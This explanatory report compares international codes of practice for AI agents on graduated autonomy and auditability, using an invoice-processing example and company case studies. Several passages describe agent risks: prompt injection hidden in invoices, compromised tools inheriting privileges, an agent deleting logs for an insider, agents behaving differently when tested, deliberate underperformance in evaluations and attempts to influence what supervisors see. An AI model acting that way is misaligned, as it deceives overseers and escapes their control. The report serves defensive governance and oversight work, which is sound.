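# International codes of practice for AI: gradual autonomy, auditability and what they oblige companies to do

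## What the codes are, who wrote them and whom they address

AI codes of practice are documents in which governments, standards bodies and research organisations set out how companies should build, test and use artificial intelligence. The older ones deal mainly with AI models and the companies that train them. Several that appeared in 2026 deal with AI agents, which are programs that use an AI model to plan steps and act through tools, such as a browser, a database or a payment system, to reach a goal. These newer codes commonly recommend that organisations increase an agent's autonomy in steps, where autonomy means how far the agent decides how to reach its goal without a person's approval. They also recommend making the agent auditable, so that someone other than the operator can establish from records what it did, under whose authority, and whether the controls on it worked.

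There is no single international code of practice for AI. The existing documents come from bodies with very different powers, and the word "code" in a title does not reliably indicate what a company is obliged to do.

### Kinds of document

The closest thing to an international code is the 2023 *Hiroshima Process International Code of Conduct for Organizations Developing Advanced AI Systems*, or Hiroshima Code, from the G7, a group of seven large industrial democracies. It offers "voluntary guidance" to organisations that develop the most advanced systems. Companies, universities, charities and public bodies may endorse it. The code sets no penalty for ignoring it, and the G7 presents it as guidance to follow while governments work out more lasting rules.

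The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025), or EU Code, gives model developers, the organisations that train AI models, a way to show that they meet their duties under the AI Act, the EU's law on artificial intelligence. According to the Commission, the chapters on transparency and copyright are for every developer of a general-purpose model, meaning one that can serve many different tasks. The third chapter, on safety and security, is only for the few developers whose models are advanced enough to carry what the Act calls systemic risk. The independent experts who led the drafting of that chapter describe the Code as "a voluntary tool" in a statement on a Future of Life Institute website, but the duties in the Act are legally binding.

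Government agencies have issued guidance specifically on agents. The Australian Signals Directorate wrote *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (the joint guidance) with five cyber security agencies from Canada, New Zealand, the United Kingdom and the United States. The joint guidance appeared in May 2026, addresses government, critical infrastructure and industry, and ends with a disclaimer that it is general and not legal advice. Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA) launched its *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (the Singapore framework) in January 2026 and revised it in May after comments from more than 60 companies. The Singapore framework is for deployers, the organisations that use an AI system in their own work or service, whether they build their agents in-house or buy them.

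Research and business bodies have written frameworks too. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Casper and Mindermann, 2026) presents the outcome of a meeting of scientists, companies and officials in Singapore, with more than 100 contributors from 13 countries. A companion report in the same volume sets out ten principles for managing the risks of agents and, under each, surveys what governments ask for and what companies already do. It describes its findings as exploratory. The World Economic Forum's *AI Agents in Action* (2026), produced with the consultancy Capgemini, is a playbook for people piloting and deploying agents.

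The Agentic AI Risk-Management Standards Profile, published in February 2026 by the University of California, Berkeley, extends the general AI risk framework of NIST, the US standards institute, to agents. According to PPC Land's *UC Berkeley unveils framework as AI agents threaten to outrun oversight* (2026), its six authors start from the premise that model-centred methods cannot cope with systems that make their own decisions. Stanford Law School's *Kill Switches Don’t Work If the Agent Writes the Policy* (2026) argues that the profile itself still relies on an architecture designed for single models, and that its controls assume the condition they are supposed to secure.

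Of the groups of codes, technical standards cover agents least. ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard from 2023, covers the policies, roles and operational controls an organisation uses to manage any kind of AI. The European standards body ETSI has published baseline cyber security requirements for AI models and systems. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners list the ETSI text as further reading, but they also count the immaturity of the relevant standards among the reasons agents are risky. Standards specifically for agents are being developed. Casper and Mindermann report a NIST initiative that began in 2026 and Chinese drafts on identity codes for agents. They also describe the AI Safety and Governance Framework 2.0 from TC260, China's cybersecurity standards committee, and call several of its terms mandates, although a committee's framework is not a statute.

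The table lists eight of these documents by date. Some also address agent developers, who build agents on models that another company may have trained.

| Document | Author and date | Addressee | Force | On autonomy | On auditability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hiroshima Code | G7, October 2023 | Model developers | Voluntary; organisations may endorse it | No mention; nearest are tool use and self-replication | Traceable decisions during development; public reports |
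| EU Code, safety and security chapter | Independent experts for the European Commission, July 2025 | Developers of the most advanced models | Voluntary to sign; signatories commit | Ability to evade human oversight is a source of risk | Documented risk process, open to the EU's AI Office |
| AI Safety and Governance Framework 2.0 | China's TC260, September 2025 | Operators of AI services, among others | Advises | "Circuit breakers" for highly autonomous operations | Operational logs of system and user activity |
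| Berkeley profile | UC Berkeley researchers, February 2026 | Organisations managing the risks of agents | Advises | A main determinant of risk, with authority and tool access | Builds on NIST's emphasis on defined roles and accountability |
| Joint guidance | Australian Signals Directorate and five partners, May 2026 | Agent developers, vendors and deployers | Advises | Graduated autonomy by name, with rollback after failures | Comprehensive logs; audits by people and software |
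| Playbook | World Economic Forum, May 2026 | Deployers | Advises | Wider autonomy only after evidence passes a "promotion gate" | Auditable written authorisation for each deployment |
| Singapore framework | IMDA, January 2026, revised May 2026 | Deployers | Advises | Gradual roll-out; autonomy as a risk factor | Traceable actions, logs, audits of human oversight |
| Companion report | Casper and Mindermann, July 2026 | Agent developers, deployers, cloud platforms | Advises | Autonomy "earned" through reliability | One of ten principles |

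### The text of the Hiroshima Code

The G7 governments list eleven actions and ask organisations to follow them in proportion to the risk. Developers should combine internal tests with independent external ones, including red-teaming, which means deliberately trying to make a system misbehave. They should test in secure environments at several points in a system's life, especially before release. Developers also "commit to devote attention" to dangers including nuclear, chemical and biological weapons, offensive hacking, bias, disinformation, and models that copy themselves or train other models. To support this testing, they should make datasets, processes and decisions traceable during development and document what they did.

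Under the third action, developers should publish a transparency report for every significant new release, covering the evaluations they ran, the system's abilities and limits, its effects on safety and society, and the results of red-teaming. The report should enable deployers and users to interpret the system's output. Under the fourth action, developers should share information about incidents and dangerous capabilities with governments, researchers and each other, with protection for intellectual property.

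The Code contains much less on oversight. The governments ask for risk management policies, accountability processes and trained staff, and they encourage organisations to assess themselves. They also undertook to propose ways of monitoring whether organisations follow the actions, which later led to public reports by companies. All this is oversight of the organisation. The governments ask developers to watch for vulnerabilities and misuse after release, but they do not ask for a person who approves an action before the system takes it, or who can stop the system halfway. The words "autonomy", "oversight" and "audit" do not occur in the Code. The nearest passages are in the list of risks, which includes self-replication and "system interaction and tool use", for instance a system's capacity to control physical equipment.

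Much of the gap is probably due to the text's age, since few companies were using agents in October 2023. When the G7 leaders (2023) welcomed the Code, they promised to review it so that it would keep up with the technology. The Hiroshima AI Process' *Documents of Achievement* also include separate guiding principles for all AI actors, not only developers.

The Code's verbs vary in strength. Organisations "commit" to attend to the listed risks, "should" publish transparency reports, and "are encouraged" to label AI-generated content. Because endorsing the Code is optional, these differences are better evidence of the drafters' priorities than of any difference in obligation.

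### Agents, autonomy and action-space

IMDA acknowledges that experts have no agreed definition of an agent and works from common features: agents plan, decide and act with some independence, over several steps, towards a goal that a user sets. The core of an agent is usually a large language model, the kind behind chatbots. The model reads its instructions and memory, produces a plan, and calls tools to carry out the steps. The deployer adds access limits, automatic guardrails, human approval requirements and logging around the model.

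According to the World Economic Forum, an agent may be the right choice when someone can state the goal and the constraints but cannot specify every step in advance. A workflow in which every step is fixed beforehand is ordinary automation, however complicated.

How much an agent can do depends on both its autonomy and its action-space, the range of actions open to it. The action-space depends on the tools the agent may use and its permissions within them. An agent confined to a sandbox, a sealed-off test environment, has a smaller action-space than one that can read the company's databases, and permission to write to those databases makes it larger still. Autonomy depends on the agent's instructions and how closely people oversee it. An agent that must follow a detailed procedure has less autonomy than one that may use its own judgement, and an agent that needs approval for each step has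 less than one whose work a person merely observes. IMDA uses four versions of a software engineering agent to show how autonomy and action-space combine.

| | Smaller action-space | Larger action-space |
|---|---|---|
| **Less autonomy** | Sees lists of files but needs approval to read any particular one; cannot write to files or reach the web | Browses the web and reads and changes files, but only with approval at each step or under a fixed procedure |
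| **More autonomy** | Searches and reads any file to diagnose a fault; cannot change files or reach outside systems | Browses the web, writes code, runs tests and deploys new features and fixes on its own |

The top right and bottom left cells show why action-space and autonomy need separate terms. The agent that reads every file without asking may misdiagnose a fault, but it cannot break the code. The agent that changes files under supervision can break a great deal, and preventing that depends on the supervisor or the procedure. Companies also limit the two in different ways. They shrink an action-space by removing a tool or a permission, and other software enforces the limit. They reduce autonomy partly through written instructions, which a model may fail to follow. In a case study on OpenClaw, an open-source agent platform, IMDA therefore advises deployers to enforce human approval in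 the surrounding system where they can, because an agent may bypass or "forget" a rule that exists only in its prompt.

The World Economic Forum makes nearly the same distinction but uses the term "authority" where IMDA uses "action-space". Authority is somewhat broader because it includes the right to represent the organisation and, if expressly granted, the right to make binding commitments. The difference can matter because an agent whose only tool sends messages to customers has a small action-space, but a promise in one of those messages could cost its owner a lot.

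In the joint guidance, the term "graduated autonomy" covers changes to both an agent's access and its autonomy. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners recommend deploying agents in phases "with progressively increasing access and autonomy", and reducing both when the agent fails.

### Auditability

Casper and Mindermann define auditability as the principle that authorised parties can reconstruct and verify an agent's decisions and actions, while it runs and afterwards. This is harder for agents than for chatbots, because an auditor has to follow a chain of tool calls, some made by other agents to which the first delegated part of the job, rather than read a saved answer.

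Auditability is easy to confuse with transparency and explainability. Suppose a company's agent pays a supplier's invoice twice. A transparency report of the kind the G7 has in mind describes what the underlying system can do and how the developer tested it, which helps a buyer but doesn't cover this payment. An explanation would cover why the agent took the second payment to be due. An audit record would show which agent called the payment tool, for what amount, with whose credentials, and whether anyone had approved it. Casper and Mindermann treat explanation under a separate principle, legibility, which is about whether people can understand the actions that auditability lets them reconstruct. The separation matters in practice because research they cite from Anthropic, a model developer, suggests that the reasoning a model writes out does not always match how it reached its result. The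 agent's own account of the double payment might therefore be plausible but wrong.

A complete log can also mislead readers about who was behind an action. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners describe a procurement agent with broad access to finance systems, email and contracts. An attacker compromises a minor tool in the agent's workflow, inherits the agent's privileges, alters contracts and approves payments. Nothing looks wrong in the logs, because every entry carries the trusted agent's identity. Casper and Mindermann's "authorised parties", who can see the records, could also all be employees of the operator, in which case the records serve internal control but give a customer, regulator or insurer no independent check.

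### Where the two ideas appear

Nearly all the documents call for auditability, as one would expect, since keeping records is an old and uncontroversial demand. Graduated autonomy appears mainly in guidance to deployers, though both of these findings need qualification.

At least seven of the eight documents in the table request records, but of different things. The Hiroshima Code requests records of how a developer built and tested a system, and the EU Code requests records of how a developer manages risk. Signatories of the EU Code give the AI Office, the Commission's enforcement body for general-purpose models, unredacted access to their safety framework within five business days of confirming it. Once a model is on the market, they review at least every 12 months whether they have kept to that framework. They also recognise that they must track information about serious incidents from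 the start, because it may later be lost or overwritten. An inspector could learn a lot about the developer from such material and still be unable to tell what an agent did inside a particular bank. The EU Code's safety chapter states that it is relevant only to providers of models and not to AI systems, although providers should consider the software into which others may build their model. The Chinese framework, the joint guidance, the Singapore framework, the playbook and the companion report request records of what a system did in operation. All five are at least partly for organisations that build or run systems for use. Auditability in the strict sense is therefore less widespread than the number of passages on documentation would suggest.

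Graduated autonomy appears plainly in four documents, all from 2026 and all addressed at least partly to deployers, but they take it to different lengths. IMDA's summary recommends a gradual roll-out with continuous monitoring. A company could satisfy this by giving the same agent to more and more staff without changing how freely it can act. The World Economic Forum is stricter. It wants thresholds fixed before release, and new evidence and new signatures before any expansion. Casper and Mindermann would let approval requirements relax as an agent proves reliable. The EU Code also has stages, but those in its safety framework depend on the model's risk. When a model reaches a higher risk tier, its developer owes stronger safeguards, regardless of the record of any particular agent built on it.

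The division makes sense because the deployer connects the tools, grants the permissions and decides who approves what. A model developer that sells access to its model may never learn of these choices. But the audience includes more than deployers. The joint guidance has sections for agent developers and vendors, and Casper and Mindermann ask agent developers, too, to use performance data in deciding when approvals can be relaxed. Some companies both train a model and sell a finished agent that runs on it, so a code about models covers only part of their business.

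Both codes for model developers may leave out graduated autonomy more because of when they were written than because of whom they address. They are older than all four texts that include it, and eight documents are too few to rule out this explanation. A revised Hiroshima Code would be a fair test. For now, the only document in the table backed by a statute leaves the idea out, and Casper and Mindermann conclude that governance lags behind the way organisations grant and adjust autonomy.

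## Deciding which tasks an agent may do, and with how much autonomy

The deployer connects an agent's tools and grants its permissions, so it also has to decide which tasks to hand over and how closely to supervise them. The codes for deployers broadly agree that an organisation should list what the agent could do, estimate how much harm each action could cause and how likely an error is, sort the actions into tiers, and give the agent only the access each tier allows. They disagree about whether an agent should do sensitive work at all.

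### Listing and scoring the actions

A hypothetical manufacturer receives 10,000 invoices a month from suppliers and wants an agent to process them. The agent would read each invoice, compare it with the order and the delivery record, and schedule the payment. It might also write to a supplier about a discrepancy, or change the bank account on file when a supplier asks. A mistaken comparison may take someone a few minutes to correct, but the manufacturer may never recover a payment to a fraudster's account. IMDA applies its risk factors to whole use cases, while the Australian Signals Directorate and its partners ask organisations to classify individual actions. Classifying individual actions is more useful here because the actions involved in processing an invoice carry different levels of risk.

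The list of an agent's actions should include their side effects. The Government of Canada's *Guide on the Use of Agentic Artificial Intelligence*, written for federal employees, describes a service agent that should only draft replies and route cases. Some of those steps automatically mark a case as closed in the ticketing system, so during a surge in demand the agent closes cases before clients have been fully served. An assessor who listed only "drafts replies" would have missed that the agent could also close cases.

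The next step is to score the risk, which IMDA treats as a function of impact (how severe the harm would be) and likelihood. IMDA lists nine factors, one of which counts toward both.

| Factor | Affects | Lower risk | Higher risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tolerance of error in the work | Impact | Summarises internal meetings | Carries out financial transactions |
| Access to sensitive data | Impact | Sees public information only | Sees customers' personal data, especially if it remembers them between sessions |
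| Access to external systems | Both | Uses an internal knowledge base | Sends data to other companies or reads the open web |
| Scope of actions | Impact | Reads a database through a few fixed tools | Writes to the database or operates a whole computer |
| Reversibility | Impact | Schedules meetings | Emails outsiders or enters into contracts |
| Autonomy | Likelihood | Follows a set procedure | Chooses every step itself |
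| Task complexity | Likelihood | Extracts action points from a transcript | Applies a nuanced data-sharing policy |
| Outside provider | Likelihood | In-house agent with full visibility | Vendor's agent with limited transparency |
| System complexity | Likelihood | One agent in a fixed sequence | Several agents that hand work to each other |

External access counts twice because an agent can leak data or overload someone else's system when it sends data out, and may read text an attacker has planted when it takes data in.

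IMDA attaches no weights to these factors and sets no cut-off between tiers, so two careful companies could place the same task in different tiers. The assessment is also somewhat circular, because the company itself chooses several of the factors, such as whether the agent can write to a database. The World Economic Forum wants the system's design settled before the final risk classification, reasoning that the same agent can carry very different risks depending on its tools, its memory and the checks on its actions. IMDA has organisations assess the risk, set limits, and then judge whether they can accept the remaining risk, so under either approach a company ends up scoring most tasks twice.

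### Matching permissions to the tier

The World Economic Forum sorts an agent's actions into permitted, conditional and prohibited, and the manufacturer could sort its invoices in the same way. Each month about 7,000 come from known suppliers and match an order and a delivery record. The agent checks these and schedules payment on its own, and the payment system holds each payment for 24 hours so that staff can recall it. Another 2,000 show a discrepancy or an unusually large amount. The agent prepares these payments, but a person must approve them. The remaining 1,000, such as invoices with changed bank details, go straight to staff, and the agent may not process them.

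IMDA counts payments among irreversible actions. A one-day hold makes a mistaken payment reversible during that day, which lowers the impact score without improving the agent. The hold only helps if somebody notices the mistake in time, and a supplier about to be paid twice has little reason to report it quickly.

Ordinary software should sort the tasks, for example by checking the account number on each invoice against the supplier register. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners want designers or operators, not the agent, to decide when an action needs approval. They also want controls that stop an agent approved for low-risk work from moving into riskier work on its own.

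The company then limits the agent's access according to the principle of least privilege, giving it only the tools and data its task needs. The invoice agent can read orders and delivery records and call a payment tool that accepts only accounts on the register, but it cannot write to the register. IMDA adds that nobody should be able to grant an agent more access than they have, and that permissions should normally expire and not be transferable. In a chain of agents, the World Economic Forum allows the second agent only permissions that the first also holds. It also suggests spending caps, because an agent stuck in a loop of tool calls can run up a large bill.

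### Why access controls come before instructions

IMDA prefers access controls to a prompt in which the manufacturer tells the agent to "never change a supplier's bank details", because an agent without write access cannot make the change even if it ignores its instructions. IMDA wants approvals enforced outside the prompt for the same reason. An administrator can also set one access rule for everyone, while different users tend to write different prompts.

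A further reason is that an attacker could hide text in an invoice to make the agent update the supplier's account, a technique called prompt injection. The Government of Canada tells its employees to treat outside text as data to analyse and never as instructions. This advice is sound, but a language model receives the company's instructions and the invoice as text in the same context, so it may treat text in the invoice as an instruction.

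An ordinary request from a colleague can do similar damage. In one of the joint guidance's hypothetical scenarios, a malicious insider asks an agent to install a security patch and clean up the firewall logs. The insider is not in the privileged IT group, but the agent deletes the logs because it has broad write access. Narrower write access would have prevented the deletion, however the request was worded.

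The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), one of the six agencies behind the joint guidance, published its own interim guidance in August 2026. The NCSC advises organisations not to rely on the model's built-in safety features, according to *NCSC has written the rules for AI that acts on its own* (Heaton, 2026). *NCSC Urges Stronger Controls for Agentic AI Systems* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that the NCSC called for sandboxing, human oversight and tight access controls.

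Access controls cannot prevent all harm. A payment tool will still carry out a wrong payment if the account is on the register. Controls are also hard to apply to agents that operate a computer through its screen and browser, because these agents can do almost anything a person could do there. Fixed rules cannot cover some risks. IMDA gives the example of harmful content, which takes so many forms that a second model may detect it better than a rule would. Where a limit is unreliable, IMDA recommends more monitoring or human review.

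### Three companies' accounts

The Singapore framework contains case studies that are companies' own accounts of going through this process. The three below describe how the companies designed limits for their agents, but not how often the agents made mistakes.

Dayos, an automation company based in Singapore, replaced its IT ticketing software with an agent. The company first scored every type of ticket on how severe a mistake would be, whether the action could be undone, and whether a person could realistically review each step.

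- **Tier 1, 60% of tickets**, covers password resets, access requests and status inquiries. The agent proposes a solution, the user confirms it or objects, and no engineer takes part. A reviewer audits a sample of these tickets biweekly.
- **Tier 2, 30% of tickets**, includes failed connections between systems and updates to the chart of accounts. The agent investigates and proposes a fix, and an engineer must approve it before anything happens.
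- **Tier 3, 10% of tickets**, includes security changes, changes to permissions and the release of software into live use. The agent does not touch them.

The percentages are shares of tickets, so they do not show how much of the work or the risk falls in each tier. Dayos's questions for assigning a tier cover how bad a mistake would be and whether people could catch it, but not how likely the agent is to make one. Leaving out likelihood is cautious, and it means Dayos does not have to estimate error rates before it has any data.

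The weak point is Tier 1. Dayos argues that every action there is reversible, so mistakes leave no lasting damage. A password reset can be reversed, but if an impostor requested it, Dayos cannot undo whatever the impostor read in the meantime. Asking the user to confirm the agent's proposal does not prevent this, because the impostor is the one confirming. The agent also assesses each ticket's urgency and complexity, so a misread ticket could end up in the wrong tier. How much this matters depends on whether the agent holds the credentials for Tier 3 work, which Dayos does not say. Dayos, which sells the platform on which it built the agent, reports that it completed the switch in 45 days and saves $121,000 a year in licence fees.

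MSD, a pharmaceutical company with 75,000 employees, sorts proposed agents into five levels of agency to decide how much scrutiny each one gets. The levels are based on factors such as the agent's permissions, the data it can see and the human oversight it has. Agents at the lower levels get a light review, those in the middle go through MSD's existing AI impact assessment, and those at the higher levels go on to an architecture review and, where appropriate, testing. MSD does not consider monitoring enough for the highest levels, so it is installing software that enforces its policies while agents run, and intends to finish before it enables those levels. By default, MSD also confines agents built into other companies' software to that software, because vendors may not have tested what their agents do across several platforms.

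Dayos sorts tasks within one agent, while MSD sorts agents across a company. A large organisation probably needs both, since a company-wide review cannot cover every ticket type and a ticket-by-ticket scheme is little help in deciding whether the company should have the agent at all.

The Singaporean bank OCBC limits its agents' authority instead of their access to sensitive material. At its private banking subsidiary, Bank of Singapore, agents help staff write memos on where a client's wealth came from. They read tax submissions, property documents, dividend statements and company reports, and draft the memo. Each agent has a narrow task, such as extracting figures or checking a draft, and starts only when a predefined workflow triggers it. People review the work at critical points, including after the agents have assessed the financial documents. The agents make no decisions about credit,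 risk or whether to accept a client.

Although the agents have no formal authority to decide, their drafts can strongly influence a busy reviewer. The Government of Canada warns that employees under pressure may come to treat an agent's recommendations as decisions. It suggests that experts occasionally do the task by hand so that the organisation can compare the results.

### Scales of autonomy

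Several bodies have published scales that describe how much an agent does without a person. The most detailed is in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025), an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University. It defines five levels by the user's role. The user may be an operator, who plans and calls on the agent for help; a collaborator, who shares the work and can take over at any time; a consultant, who advises while the agent leads; an approver, who hears from the agent only when it is stuck or about to do something consequential; or an observer, who can read the logs and press an emergency off-switch. IMDA gives a four-level version without the consultant, citing the essay.

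The Government of Canada explains its four levels of autonomy using the example of scheduling a meeting. At the first level, the system suggests times and a person sends the invitations. At the second, the system drafts an invitation for a person to approve. At the third, it acts on a general instruction, such as "arrange a meeting next week", and notifies the user. At the fourth, it watches for changes in people's availability, proposes or makes new arrangements within set limits, and refers exceptions to a person.

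| Scale | Levels, from least to most autonomous | The person's part at the top level |
|---|---|---|
| Feng and colleagues | User as operator, collaborator, consultant, approver, observer | Reads logs; can switch the agent off |
| IMDA | Human operates, collaborates, approves, observes | May audit actions afterwards |
| Government of Canada | Assistive, semi-autonomous, high autonomy, adaptive autonomy | Handles exceptions |
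| NCSC, as Heaton summarises it | Human in the loop, on the loop, out of the loop | None while the agent acts |

The scales differ even at their highest levels. The most autonomous agent on Canada's scale still refers exceptions to a person, whereas the most autonomous agent in the Knight Institute essay has no way to accept help. The terms also vary. In Heaton's summary, an agent that needs approval for each step has a human "on the loop", but the joint guidance, which the NCSC helped to write, covers approvals under "human in the loop". The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry group, complains that organisations lack a common vocabulary for agents' autonomy, whereas for cars and drones the required controls already increase with the level. Until there is a common vocabulary, a buyer told that an agent is "level 3" will need to ask which scale is meant.

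Feng and colleagues' main argument is that autonomy is a design decision, separate from how capable the agent is. They describe one agent, with the same model, tools and request, at all five levels of autonomy. A company can require a very capable agent to consult its user before each action, or let a simple one run calculations all day unsupervised. If they are right, a better model is not in itself a reason for a company to loosen its supervision.

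They also propose certificates, in which an outside body would state the highest level at which an agent may operate with given tools in a given setting. To find the level, testers would run the agent alone and then add human help until it reached a set success rate. An agent that succeeds alone would count as level 5. This fits awkwardly with their argument that the deployer chooses how much supervision an agent must accept, because the test measures how much help the agent needs.

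For a deployer, a bigger problem is that one agent may work at several levels. Dayos's agent handles a password reset on its own but needs an engineer to repair a failed connection. The invoice agent acts alone on 7,000 invoices, needs approval for 2,000 and has no role in the rest. A level describes an agent doing a particular task, so giving the whole agent a single level would hide differences that the assessment should show.

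None of the four scales has a separate level for the 24-hour hold. It fits the sixth level of a ten-level automation scale described by VentureBeat, a technology news site. At that level, the computer gives a person a limited time to veto an action before carrying it out. This is a useful middle ground between approving every action and approving none for high-volume tasks with a natural delay, such as payments.

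### Whether sensitive work should be off limits

The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners write that organisations should "only use agentic AI for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks". IMDA treats sensitive data as a factor that raises risk, but accepts agents working with it if the limits are strong enough. Its examples include a payroll agent at Terminal 3, a data privacy company in Hong Kong. Before each monthly run, the head of human resources issues a credential that fixes which records the agent may use and the most it may pay. Salaries and bank details stay in a protected hardware environment. The agent works with reference codes instead, and the hardware blocks anything the credential does not allow. However, IMDA advises against using OpenClaw in its default form in systems that handle sensitive data or financial transactions.

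The best argument for the agencies' rule is that nobody can yet verify the limits well enough. The agencies argue that gaps in current evaluation methods make it nearly impossible to validate an agent's security reliably, and that agents may behave differently during testing. Their scenarios begin with ordinary mistakes, such as an organisation granting broad access to save time and never reviewing it. An organisation can usually survive such a mistake in low-risk work, but it may not if personal data is involved, because it cannot recall a leak. A flat rule also suits organisations that lack the staff to judge whether a vendor's controls work, and there are probably many.

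The best argument for IMDA's approach is that the sensitivity of data is a poor guide to what an agent can do with it. OCBC's agents read tax submissions but cannot accept or reject a client, and Terminal 3's agent runs a payroll without seeing any salaries. Engineers can also check an agent's permissions much more easily than they can check whether a model will act as intended. The agencies' rule, taken literally, would leave a company few uses for an agent, since most inboxes and customer records contain something sensitive. Employees might then build their own agents without telling anyone. The World Economic Forum already describes staff making agents on platforms that need little code.

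Part of the dispute depends on whether the company measures the risk before or after it applies limits. If "low-risk" refers to the risk that remains after the limits, Terminal 3's payroll might qualify. It would still not be "non-sensitive", so the two documents do conflict over that word.

The joint guidance is also less strict in its later pages. For high-stakes actions, it recommends human approval in addition to agreement among several agents, a safeguard that would be unnecessary if agents never took such actions. Its conclusion advises organisations to begin with low-risk tasks, which implies that other tasks may follow. The Government of Canada takes roughly this position, putting low-risk internal work first and higher-impact uses later. According to Heaton, the NCSC's August guidance calls for stronger controls the more freely an agent acts. But the six agencies have not withdrawn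 their advice to use agents "only" for low-risk tasks. The Canadian Centre for Cyber Security's *Careful adoption of agentic AI* (2026), its web edition of the joint guidance, still presented agents as a way to automate low-risk tasks after an update in September.

Neither side has much evidence. The agencies' scenarios are invented, and IMDA's cases come from companies describing their own successes. On the arguments alone, IMDA's approach seems better if an organisation can enforce limits in software and test that they work. Otherwise, the agencies' rule seems better.

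On a strict reading of the joint guidance, the invoice agent could at most compare invoices with orders, and staff would make all the payments. Under IMDA's approach, it could schedule the 7,000 as planned. The manufacturer could narrow the gap between the two approaches by borrowing Terminal 3's idea. Ordinary software would remove the account number from each invoice, and the agent would give the payment system only a supplier code. The agent would then handle much less sensitive data, although a wrong payment would cost as much as before.

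## Widening autonomy in stages, and withdrawing it

Even if the manufacturer decides that its invoice agent may one day schedule 7,000 payments a month on its own, it would be unwise to allow this from the start, when the company has a risk assessment but no record of what the agent does with real invoices. The codes for deployers therefore recommend graduated autonomy, which lets the company build that record while the agent can do little harm.

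### What the codes recommend

The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners call widening an agent's autonomy in stages "progressive deployment". They reason that an agent's risk varies a great deal with its permissions, so tight limits at the start contain the damage while operators and users learn what the agent does badly. They say the organisation should then evaluate the agent continuously to decide when to expand its scope and when to roll it back. At each stage, people should both oversee the agent and understand it. A team can approve every action of an agent without knowing how it tends to fail. Elsewhere in the joint guidance, the agencies recommend rules that automatically restrict an agent's permissions when it behaves unexpectedly, and saved versions that the operator can restore. They do not define the stages or say who should approve a move from one to the next.

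IMDA is more specific about what to widen. A company can start with trained or experienced users, a short list of trusted tools, or lower-risk internal systems. Each limits the harm a new agent can do. IMDA addresses autonomy itself in its advice on managing changes, which includes "autonomy adjustments" among the material changes that may need a full governance review.

The World Economic Forum supplies most of the procedure. The organisation keeps a written authorisation for each deployment, called an Agent Capability and Authorization Profile. The risk tier in that document determines how much evidence the organisation needs before release and at each later promotion gate. A named risk owner approves the first delegation of authority and every expansion after it. The World Economic Forum also wants evidence that the agent is useful, such as its accuracy compared with human staff or the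 time it saves, so an agent that is safe but not useful would have a weak case for promotion.

### Four stages for one agent

None of the three documents lays out a complete sequence of stages, but adding the World Economic Forum's sandbox to a simplified version of IMDA's levels of human involvement gives four. The table applies them to the manufacturer's 7,000 routine invoices. The 2,000 invoices with discrepancies or unusually large amounts would stop at the approval stage, and the 1,000 that go straight to staff would never enter the sequence.

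| Stage | What the agent does | Evidence needed to move on | Who decides | What sends it back |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sandbox | Processes old invoices with a dummy payment tool | Few enough errors, including on planted frauds; pause and rollback work | Deployment owner and risk owner | Any attempt to exceed its access stops the test |
| Proposes only | Recommends payments on live invoices; staff make them | Recommendations match decisions that staff made independently | Risk owner, advised by accounts staff | Too many errors, or a new kind of error |
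| Acts with approval | Prepares payments, which the system releases once a person approves | A second check of a sample finds few enough errors; no payment bypassed approval | Risk owner, with new signatures | Too many errors, or any unapproved payment |
| Acts under observation | Schedules payments; staff check a sample and can recall payments for 24 hours | None, but regular reviews renew the permission | Risk owner, at each review | Errors, drift, or a change of model, tool or data source |

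The sandbox should closely resemble the live system but make irreversible actions impossible. The World Economic Forum wants tests there to include missing information, failing tools, attacks, and situations where the agent should call in a person. IMDA adds that testers should examine the whole workflow as well as the final output, and repeat tests, because an agent can respond differently to the same input. It describes a trial by Google and Singaporean agencies in which an agent helped citizens apply for social assistance. In a significant number of cases the agent included personal details that the application did not need, a problem that testers would have missed if they had checked only whether the form was complete. According to its logged reasoning, the agent sometimes thought the details were relevant and sometimes assumed it had to pass on everything it had.

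At the proposal stage, the agent reads live invoices but has no payment tool. Staff should decide on each invoice before they see the agent's recommendation, since otherwise agreement may only show that they followed the agent. This is expensive, because the company pays for the agent while staff still do all the work by hand. When staff and the agent disagree, someone also has to determine which decision was right, because staff make mistakes too.

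Once the agent can make payments with human approval, the manufacturer has to learn whether the payments are right and whether the approval step works. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners recommend regularly testing an agent's ability to get around human approval and other safeguards. A high approval rate is weak evidence by itself that the payments are right, because a tired reviewer may approve nearly everything. The manufacturer could have a second reviewer check a sample of the payments without knowing what the first decided.

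An agent's autonomy is not permanent, even at the last stage. The World Economic Forum wants the organisation to rerun the original tests at set intervals and hold scheduled reviews.

Withdrawing autonomy should be much easier than granting it. Granting it requires evidence and signatures, but an on-call operations owner should be able to pause the agent or revoke its access immediately, and software can restrict permissions even sooner. How much autonomy the agent loses depends on the failure. If it misreads one supplier's new invoice format, the company can require approval for that supplier alone. The World Economic Forum lists warning signs that call for immediate containment, including unusual accumulation of data or credentials, attempts to influence what supervisors see, and deliberate underperformance in evaluations. An agent that behaves like this should not go back to the approval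 stage, because the information it gives the reviewer may be misleading.

A company also needs people who can take the work back. IMDA warns that staff may forget how to run a critical process by hand once agents have taken it over. If the manufacturer has cut its accounts team to just enough people to check samples, it cannot return 7,000 invoices a month to human approval, even when its written procedure requires it.

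### GovTech's phased rollout

The most detailed public example in the Singapore framework comes from GovTech, the agency that builds digital services for Singapore's government. In October 2025 it gave its developers two coding assistants that could act as agents, Windsurf and GitHub Copilot, and added Claude Code in April 2026. Before the rollout, it tested for common failures and attacks and put controls in place.

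In the first phase, only GovTech's own employees could use the assistants, because GovTech could train a small group in one organisation. They could use the assistants only on systems that were not critical infrastructure and had lower levels of data access, and could not connect them to outside tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for such connections. During this phase, GovTech built central logging and monitoring, tried out a process for connecting to approved MCP servers from a sealed environment, and had testers attack the new guardrails.

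The second phase, which was beginning when IMDA published the case, extends the assistants to developers in other government agencies and then to vendors and contractors. Outside tools are also added gradually, starting with the design program Figma and later including the code platform GitLab, and GovTech's own developers get access first.

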